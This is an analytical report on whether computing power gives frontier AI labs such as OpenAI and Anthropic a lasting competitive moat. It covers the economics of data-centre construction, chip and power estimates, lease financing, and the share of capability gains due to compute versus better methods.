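# Frontier AI, the data-centre buildout and whether compute moats last

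## What is a compute moat, and what is the argument about?

A compute moat is a lasting competitive advantage that a company has because its rivals cannot get as much computing power, which the industry calls "compute". People mostly use the phrase about the companies, known as labs, that build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. The best-equipped labs are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. All five get the compute to run their models from specialised chips in data centres.

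### What a lab does with its compute

A lab uses compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gains abilities. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that the lab never releases. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions.

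Experiments take a surprisingly large share. In 2024, by the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs at only 9.6% of that $5 billion. They found shares of 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to open their books when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. (These are shares of money. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic.)

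This split matters for the argument about moats because it affects how much an imitator has to spend. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who can see what worked at the frontier may be able to skip much of the exploration.

Inference has been catching up with research as a use of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Extra compute might therefore help a lab build better models or serve more customers, and people who argue about moats do not always specify which advantage they mean.

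### Operations, chips and gigawatts

Companies and researchers report compute in three units, and it is easy to confuse them.

Operations measure the total number of additions and multiplications in a training run. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". H100-equivalents measure how fast a collection of chips can work. One H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in the early 2020s, can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and a chip with twice that peak speed counts as two H100-equivalents. Gigawatts measure the electrical power the equipment can draw.

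To get from speed to work, multiply by time and by the fraction of peak speed that the chips really achieve. Suppose a lab wants to perform $10^{25}$ operations on 10,000 H100s. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is about half as high, and Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training achieves 15 to 35% of it. At 25%:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.25} \approx 4 \text{ million seconds, or about 47 days}$$

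Converting gigawatts to H100-equivalents takes more guesswork. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the method. The power that OpenAI added each year is divided among Nvidia's chip generations in proportion to that year's sales. Dividing each share by the power that one installed chip needs gives the number of chips, which are then weighted by speed. An installed H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100-equivalents with the older chips and about 1,210 with the newer ones, so two companies with the same number of gigawatts can have very different amounts of compute.

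Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is uncertain partly because it is unclear whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or whole sites, including cooling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million, well within that range.

### Owning and renting

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI labs have to share them with advertising systems and, in Google's case, with paying cloud customers.

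The buildings often have yet another owner. *Steel, Servers and Power*, a 2024 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the usual arrangement. A property developer buys land and power and offers a large technology company a lease of 15 or 20 years. Once the lease is signed, the developer uses it to borrow the money for construction. The lenders rely on the tenant's credit, so they don't need to predict demand for AI. When a lab later signs a deal for capacity, it gets reserved chips, networking and storage, as Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains, but no real estate.

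Labs defend renting as prudent. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described the company's approach in January 2026 as "partnering rather than owning", though by July she was saying "We can own, partner, or buy" in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). Labs even rent from competitors. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement, which either side can cancel, to supply Anthropic with capacity for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

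### Four tests for a moat

The word "moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) quotes a 1999 article in which Buffett told investors to look for a company's competitive advantage and "above all, the durability of that advantage". Patents, a strong brand, a high cost of entry and low costs due to size can all be moats. Spending a lot of money does not by itself create a moat, since a rival may be able to spend as much or may not need to.

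For computing capacity to be a moat, four things have to be true of it:

- It is scarce. If rivals can buy the same capacity at the same price whenever they want it, there is no advantage in having bought early. Supply was certainly tight in the first months of 2026, when the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).
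- The company controls it. A lab that rents has to ask whether the owner can cancel, raise the price at renewal or give the chips to a lab of its own.
- It keeps its value. Chips get old, and a latecomer buys better ones. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, which shrinks what any stock of chips is worth as a barrier.
- It decides who wins. More compute has to turn into better models, cheaper service or more customers, and the effect has to be large enough to outweigh differences in talent, data and access to users.

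An asset can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, capacity might be extremely scarce for two years and make its owners a lot of money, but not keep anyone out of the market in the third year.

### The case that compute is a moat

Sequoia's essay gave an early version of the claim. In 2024 labs were planning to train on about 300,000 chips at once, ten times as many as before, and no existing building could hold them. A lab would have to spend 18 to 24 months on construction before it could start training. Sequoia concluded that "construction efficiency may matter more than research breakthroughs".

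OpenAI's leaders have since shifted their emphasis from training to customers. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) called compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and compared the company's capacity with its revenue. Capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar takes this to mean that more compute would have brought in customers faster. The parallel growth can't establish that by itself, because a company with more revenue can also buy more compute, and Friar describes each as contributing to the other.

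In April OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", quoted in Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI wrote that "compute is now a product constraint" and that Anthropic was on a "meaningfully smaller curve". It sent the memo just after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI was defending an expensive construction programme to the investors paying for it, and its figures for Anthropic were its own estimates.

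Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in June that if all the leading labs' models keep improving quickly and at roughly the same pace, the lab with the most compute will win in the end. The reasoning is that demand for compute will exceed supply. Perhaps 10 or 20 million people were using agents (models that work through a task in many steps, with tools and little human input), while about a billion were using ChatGPT. If those billion people start to use agents too, nobody will have enough chips, and customers will go where there is capacity.

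The strongest version of the argument comes from Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Patel warned that technology giants without "the most compute or among the most compute" would lose. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he explained how this could happen. A megawatt of compute typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one. A company that earns that much from a megawatt can outbid everybody else for the next one and put the profit into training a better model, which then earns still more per megawatt. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50% in 2027. New chips also do three to five times as much work per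 watt as the previous generation, so whoever buys the most now gets an even larger share of the world's computing capacity. If the trend continues, the two labs will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

Brockman assumes that models are about equally good, so compute decides which lab leads. Dylan Patel instead argues that the two labs start with models that earn more than anyone else's, and that this revenue pays for their compute.

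He said the argument holds only if the labs are free to release their best models, and that their suppliers may take much of the profit by raising prices, as SpaceX did when it charged $25 million or more per megawatt. He also acknowledged that Chinese models are "not that far behind", even though leading Chinese labs, ByteDance excepted, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each and he expects Anthropic to end 2026 with more than 5,000. For now, he said, the difference in compute does not matter that much, partly because even Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts at a time for the main training run of Mythos. He expects training to use a larger share of total compute as models take over research work.

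### The case that it is not

The opposing view takes its slogan, "We have no moat", from an internal Google memo. A senior engineer, whom Daniel names as Luke Sernau, circulated the memo in April 2023, and it leaked a month later. SemiAnalysis published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), noting that the firm disagreed with it.

Sernau was reacting to what outsiders had done with Meta's LLaMA model in the few weeks since it leaked in early March. They had immediately begun to improve it using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional numbers that represent the changes to them. An update cost about $100 and took less than a day. Many people could also improve the same model one after another by stacking their updates, whereas a company that retrained a giant model from scratch discarded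 such improvements. Koala, a model from Berkeley, cost $100 to train, and more than half of the time users either preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference. "We have no secret sauce", Sernau wrote, and he doubted that anyone would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

Most of the cheap models on Sernau's list started from LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train. His evidence was about how quickly and cheaply others can build on an existing capable model, not about what the first such model has to cost.

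Grogan (2026) tries to close that gap in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses. Grogan argues that pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is "not a durable competitive moat". His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). In January 2025 it matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. Nine months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected that a training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan also points to GPT-5, which OpenAI pre-trained with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and improved mainly through later stages of training.

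On this view, customers have little reason to stay with a lab. They can switch to another model "in an afternoon", so the profit goes to whoever has private data, a place in the customer's daily work and a record of reliability. Grogan argues that the labs spent so much because their investors were also their suppliers. Amazon, for example, put $8 billion into Anthropic, which spent heavily on Amazon's cloud. Such spending came back to the investors as revenue and made the business look harder to enter than it was. Grogan does think the cloud companies have a moat, because moving a large organisation's data and software to another provider is slow and expensive.

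The $6 million covers training but leaves out the experiments before it, which Denain and Wu found to be the largest part elsewhere. Grogan also wrote in March 2026, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable; by August, Dylan Patel was reporting that Anthropic had made a profit in the second quarter. One of Grogan's reasons for discounting pre-training is that models now do more of their reasoning while they answer, but that also takes compute, at the inference stage, where Brockman expects the shortage. Grogan could therefore be right about pre-training even if Brockman is right about capacity.

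A more modest form of the counterargument does not depend on open models having caught up. In a review of its work in 2025, Epoch AI observed that the capabilities of the best models are likely to be widely available in less than a year. A lab that stopped improving its models would soon have nothing special to sell, unless it offered something besides the model. Much of the disagreement is over whether this favours the companies with the most compute, which can afford to keep improving their models, or just makes each lead too short to be worth the money.

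### What causes the building, and what the buildings protect

Both sides tend to conflate why companies are building so many data centres with whom those data centres protect, though the two questions can have different answers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. The rest went to things like recommendation systems, image and video generation, and smaller companies' models.

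A data centre could therefore be built for frontier AI without giving any lab lasting protection. A cloud company that can rent the same chips to Anthropic this year and to OpenAI the next has less reason to care which of them wins. Conversely, chips bought for other purposes can give a lab an advantage. By outside estimates, around half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 was used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Meta did not need a frontier model to justify buying those chips, but it can move them to its lab whenever it likes, a reserve that a start-up without an advertising business lacks.

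## Are frontier AI models driving the construction of data centres?

Frontier AI set off the construction boom, and OpenAI and Anthropic now account for about half of the unfilled orders at the big cloud companies. But training and running frontier models is probably not yet the main use of AI chips.

### How much companies are building

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) at $154 billion in 2023, slightly less than the year before. It rose to $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year from 2028 to 2030.

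Other counts differ because they cover different companies or define capital expenditure differently. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and adds new finance leases to cash spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the same trend to 2027. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, leaves out Oracle and adds up what the other four companies say they will spend. A forecast by the market research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, includes the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

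| Count | Companies | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $416bn | $777bn | about $1.1tn |
| Epoch AI | Five | nearly $500bn | $770bn | over $1tn |
| Fitzgerald | Four | – | $720–740bn | about $1tn |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Nine | about $465bn | $957bn | over $1.5tn |

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. For example, only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Still, these sums are large relative to the whole American economy. S&P Global (2026) reports that the five American hyperscalers' share of capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, and that analysts expect it to reach 52% by 2028.

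The same five companies have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to Bloomberg's October 2026 count, which 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) relays in Chinese. This consists of $1.3 trillion in lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it had been a year earlier. The combined total had been nearly $2.4 trillion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

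Dollar figures can mislead when prices are changing, so it helps to count chips as well. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in total, three times as many as a year earlier. These are estimates, and Epoch AI says most of the figures in its *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI separately calculated that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

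### From a better model to a building site

According to the argument that frontier models drive data-centre construction, a better model brings in customers, whose payments, and the prospect of more, persuade investors to fund the lab. The lab can then sign multi-year contracts for capacity, and cloud companies, property developers and lenders rely on those contracts to build and finance data centres.

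Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces a $50 billion construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was less than $9 billion. Anthropic needed machines and somewhere to put them, and its deals meant it did not have to pay the full cost of either up front.

For the machines, it agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips, for five years. A company created just for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and repay the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom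 supports but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. (The gap overstates what Broadcom's promise is worth, because the unsupported lenders also get their money back last.)

Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for the buildings before construction started. They are building 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Fluidstack, a cloud company that will rent it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack can't pay its rent.

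Investors arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. So lenders will finance construction based on expected revenue, at least when a richer company shares the risk.

Much of the cloud companies' order backlog now consists of the same kind of contract. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have yet to deliver. This is the best evidence that the two labs are driving future construction.

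The Information notes that the infrastructure for AI chips can take years to finance and build. This is one reason labs order so early, and it means they have to guess how much they will need long before they have the customers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026) quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, on why this is difficult. Small differences in weekly or monthly growth compound, he explains, so a forecast even a year or two ahead has to allow for a "really, really wide" range of outcomes. A lab has to turn customers away if it orders too little and may go bankrupt if it orders too much.

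Cloud companies face a milder form of the same problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the present to the early years of Amazon Web Services, when Amazon also invested for years before demand caught up. He told analysts in October that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity if it did.

The big technology companies are "in a game of leapfrog now", the analyst Brent Thill told Fortune (2026). A company that fears falling behind may also build because a competitor has built, whether or not it has customers lined up. Frontier AI would still be the reason for the building, but the building would be very weak evidence of how much people want to use frontier AI.

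### Does the timing fit?

Purchases of AI chips jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, as one would expect if frontier models set off the boom. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research, a firm that tracks data centres, told Channel Dive that spending and new capacity had both "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch.

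In Vanguard's series, hyperscalers' total spending did not increase in 2023, even though Nvidia's sales tripled that year. The most likely explanation is that hyperscalers initially moved money from other equipment to AI chips, and that newer customers, such as specialised cloud companies, bought many of the remaining chips.

The timing of the boom doesn't show what each buyer wanted the chips for. The transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, also improved recommendation systems and image generation, and a company that started buying chips in 2023 may have wanted them for those uses.

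Anthropic's growth in 2026 is a cleaner test because it was unexpected. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* found early signs that Anthropic's growth was slowing from tenfold to sevenfold a year, and cited reporting that both labs expected to grow more slowly in 2026. Instead, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, and passed $47 billion by May.

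In April Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and began renting compute from CoreWeave. By 20 May it had also made a deal with SpaceX for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. That deal costs more per year than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Anthropic's compute bill was about $3 billion in the first quarter and, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, nearly $10 billion in the third.

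In this case revenue came before most of the new capacity, though Anthropic could serve the extra customers only because it already had chips, including those in a very large campus that Amazon had built for it in Indiana. Still, the spring contracts are hard to explain without the jump in revenue.

The cloud companies also raised their spending plans. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders began 2026 expecting to spend a little over $640 billion that year, and by July they expected to spend $720 billion to $745 billion. Demand from labs probably accounts for some of the increase, though memory chip prices also rose.

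### Why OpenAI's curves match

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argues that compute brings in revenue, citing how closely the company's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, and its sales grew together. The table below adds Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power those gigawatts provided.

| End of year | Power | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Annualised revenue | Revenue per watt | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
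|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | $2bn | $10 | about $19,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6bn | $10 | about $16,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | over $20bn | about $10.50 | about $11,500 |

OpenAI's revenue per watt barely changed in two years, but three data points are too few to tell why. Customers may have been waiting for capacity, or OpenAI may have spent a steady fraction of its revenue on compute. Better models may also have brought in both subscribers and investors, or managers may have planned capacity from a sales forecast that turned out to be about right.

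The match also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew about 17-fold over the two years, while its revenue grew about tenfold. OpenAI therefore earned about 40% less per H100-equivalent at the end than at the beginning.

Only about half of OpenAI's $16.3 billion compute bill in 2025 went to inference, the computing that serves customers. Inference spending rose to roughly 4.5 times its 2024 level, while annualised revenue grew 3.3-fold. That gap would be surprising if paying customers had wanted more computing power than OpenAI could supply, though free users and falling prices could account for it.

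A cleaner test would need capacity to change for a reason unrelated to sales, such as a construction delay. If revenue then fell short while customers waited, capacity would have been the limit on revenue.

### Capability sped up, but chip sales did not

Models started improving faster in 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks models can complete, and its results show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

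If construction closely followed capability, it should have accelerated too, perhaps a year or two later. The evidence that it did is mixed. Hyperscaler spending, as measured by Epoch AI, has grown at a fairly steady 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In February 2026 Epoch AI extended that trend to predict $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. Vanguard's annual totals show growth accelerating from 56% in 2024 to 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, but higher component prices explain part of the 2026 figure. Sales of computing capacity, which prices don't distort, show no acceleration after 2023.

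Frontier AI may well be driving the data-centre boom even if each new model doesn't change the pace of construction. Companies plan sites years ahead, and factories can only expand so fast. In 2024, the labs sped up progress without a matching jump in the growth of chip supply.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped labs used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. This estimate is the main evidence against the simple view that frontier AI models are driving the construction of data centres.

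For the labs, You started from each company's disclosures. OpenAI publishes its power capacity, and SpaceX's data centres are well documented. Anthropic's total was harder to determine, and You relied partly on a rival's estimate. Together the three probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20 to 30% of the world total. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and You guessed that each company's frontier lab uses around half of its compute, which adds about 15%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting those chips would add at most another 5%.

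The world total depends on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in crates or half-installed. You's main scenario assumes a lag of one quarter, which leaves 16 million in operation, while a lag of two quarters would leave 12 million.

In September Epoch AI published more careful estimates for the five labs. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which gives these shares:

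| Lag between sale and operation | Working H100-equivalents | Share used by the five labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 31% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 51% |

"Less than half" therefore holds unless the lag is close to two quarters. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, well before a cloud company receives them. Epoch AI's documentation gives a range of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value. A longer lag would also reduce the estimate for OpenAI, because fewer of its chips would be from the newest generation. The last row of the table therefore probably overstates the share a little.

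The guesses about Google and Meta are a bigger weakness. Neither company says how much compute its frontier lab uses, and the lab's use is hard to separate from the rest of the company's, since research at Google DeepMind may also improve Google's other products.

You does not attempt a full breakdown of the remaining compute. Open-weight models, biology and robotics probably take some of it, and recommendation systems probably take a large share. Meta credits them with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos, and You thinks the extra revenue could easily reach tens of billions of dollars a year. That would justify buying a lot of chips even if Meta had no frontier lab.

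Builders respond to new orders, though, so shares of new capacity matter more here than shares of existing capacity. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together added about 2.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or about 18% of the roughly 13 million that chipmakers sold that year. Dylan Patel's figure for 2026 is about 30%, which would be a big increase but would still leave most new chips to everyone else.

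Frontier labs also created some of the demand from "everybody else". A start-up that rents chips to run an open-weight model isn't a frontier lab, but it might not exist if ChatGPT had failed. Frontier labs also tend to use the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Anthropic now uses several of the sites that have held it. You's conclusion was that labs like OpenAI may have started the buildout but "are not wholly responsible for it".

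### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

Because they use a minority of the world's chips, OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than chip production for a while by taking a larger share. You worked out roughly how long this could last. Suppose the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples:

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = 20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

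The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% after five. It would reach 100% a few months later.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the labs reach 80% in about three years. If the labs' growth also slows, to threefold a year, they reach only about 50% after five years. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies some slowing. Patel predicts that the two labs will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, which is a little higher than the 47% in You's illustration for that date.

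Taking a larger share may not be easy. Long contracts tie up much of the remaining compute, and a lab may have to pay a premium to get it, as Anthropic probably did for Colossus 1.

Once the headroom is gone, the labs can grow only as fast as the industry does. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, You calculates, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means over $4 trillion in 2029, or about 4% of the world's current economic output. This would be feasible, You thinks, only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that speedup, progress would continue, because even flat spending would add chips for years, and the chips would keep getting better.

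### Money, memory and power

Other limits, most visibly money, could take effect before then. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing about 70% a year and the cash from their operations only about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in. Over the preceding twelve months, the four largest spenders still had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, but that was 70% less than a year before. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Oracle, which ran short first, doesn't expect to generate spare cash again until 2028.

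Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the figure as high as $50 billion. The Information therefore argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's financing concludes the opposite, at least for the near term, because if investors would lend nearly $50 billion for a company with less than $9 billion in revenue, they will probably lend more now that the company is much larger.

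That seems right for the next year or so, but the arrangement relies on guarantors. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use it for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028. If later deals had the same terms as the first, Broadcom would be guaranteeing several hundred billion dollars of others' debt.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, can hold back chip production. This memory now makes up 63% of the cost of the chips' components, up from 52% in early 2024. A shortage also makes spending overstate the pace of construction, because companies pay more for the same equipment. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that higher component costs are part of the reason for TrendForce's large spending forecast.

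The chips also need electricity. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) quotes the head of a cloud infrastructure company saying in April that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". A site with a large grid connection, permits and a construction crew is worth far more than an empty field, which is why Anthropic and Fluidstack spread their programme over several developers instead of waiting for one. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

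### How far to trust the announcements

Announced plans are a poor guide to what companies will build. Bloomberg's $3 trillion includes leases that Meta will pay off over as long as 30 years, Meta's consumer gadgets, and licences for films and other content at Alphabet and Amazon. The companies also don't all disclose the same things. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley total of about $3 trillion, but for seven companies, including Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the others.

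Adding up announcements can count the same data centre more than once, because it may appear in a lab's contract with a cloud company, in the cloud company's lease and in the developer's order for equipment.

Deals also change, and their wording often lets the parties scale back. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes new partnerships forming while "old ones fade away". Anthropic's agreement with the chipmaker AMD, for instance, is for "up to" 2 gigawatts. OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered a trillion dollars of cloud services, more than ten times their combined annualised revenue in the first half of 2026. If their growth stalls, they won't be able to pay for everything they have ordered, and the cloud companies will have to renegotiate or find other customers. Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) reports that some investors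 already fear construction is too far ahead of demand.

So far, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI spending. In January 2026 Wall Street analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital expenditure for the year, according to The Next Web (2026). By July they expected about $730 billion.

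## How much of a lead in capability does computing power explain?

Up to early 2025, the best models were mostly those trained with the most compute. Progress since then seems to have come more from better methods. But compute still matters, because labs use a great deal of it to find those methods, and some methods help only in very large training runs.

### Effective compute

Two labs can train on the same chips for the same length of time and end up with very different models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training compute. Using more compute moves a model up along the curve. A better method, such as a better way to filter training data, moves the whole curve left, so a model needs less compute to reach the same capability.

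Researchers combine the two effects in a quantity called effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Suppose a lab trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations. A year later it trains another with four times as many, and its methods have become three times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown 12-fold, so the new model should be about as good as one trained with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations using the old methods.

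Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit using logarithms. In this example, extra compute gets $\log 4 / \log 12$, or 56%. If the methods had become six times as efficient instead of three, compute's share would fall to 44%. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain include both three and six, so people whose estimates are fairly close can disagree about which factor contributes more.

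### The evidence that scale wins at the frontier

The most direct attempt to divide the credit comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They gathered data on 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they recorded its developer, its release date, its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

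$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score after a correction for lucky guesses, and $C$ is training compute. The term $\delta$ is progress that all developers share, $\nu$ is a particular developer's advantage (the "secret sauce"), and $\varepsilon$ is what is specific to one model. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, which means ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

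Dividing any of the other effects by $\beta_c$ (0.79) converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute, expressed as a power of ten. The effect for the last period is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about $10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$ times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score. Differences between developers were bigger. The most efficient companies used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

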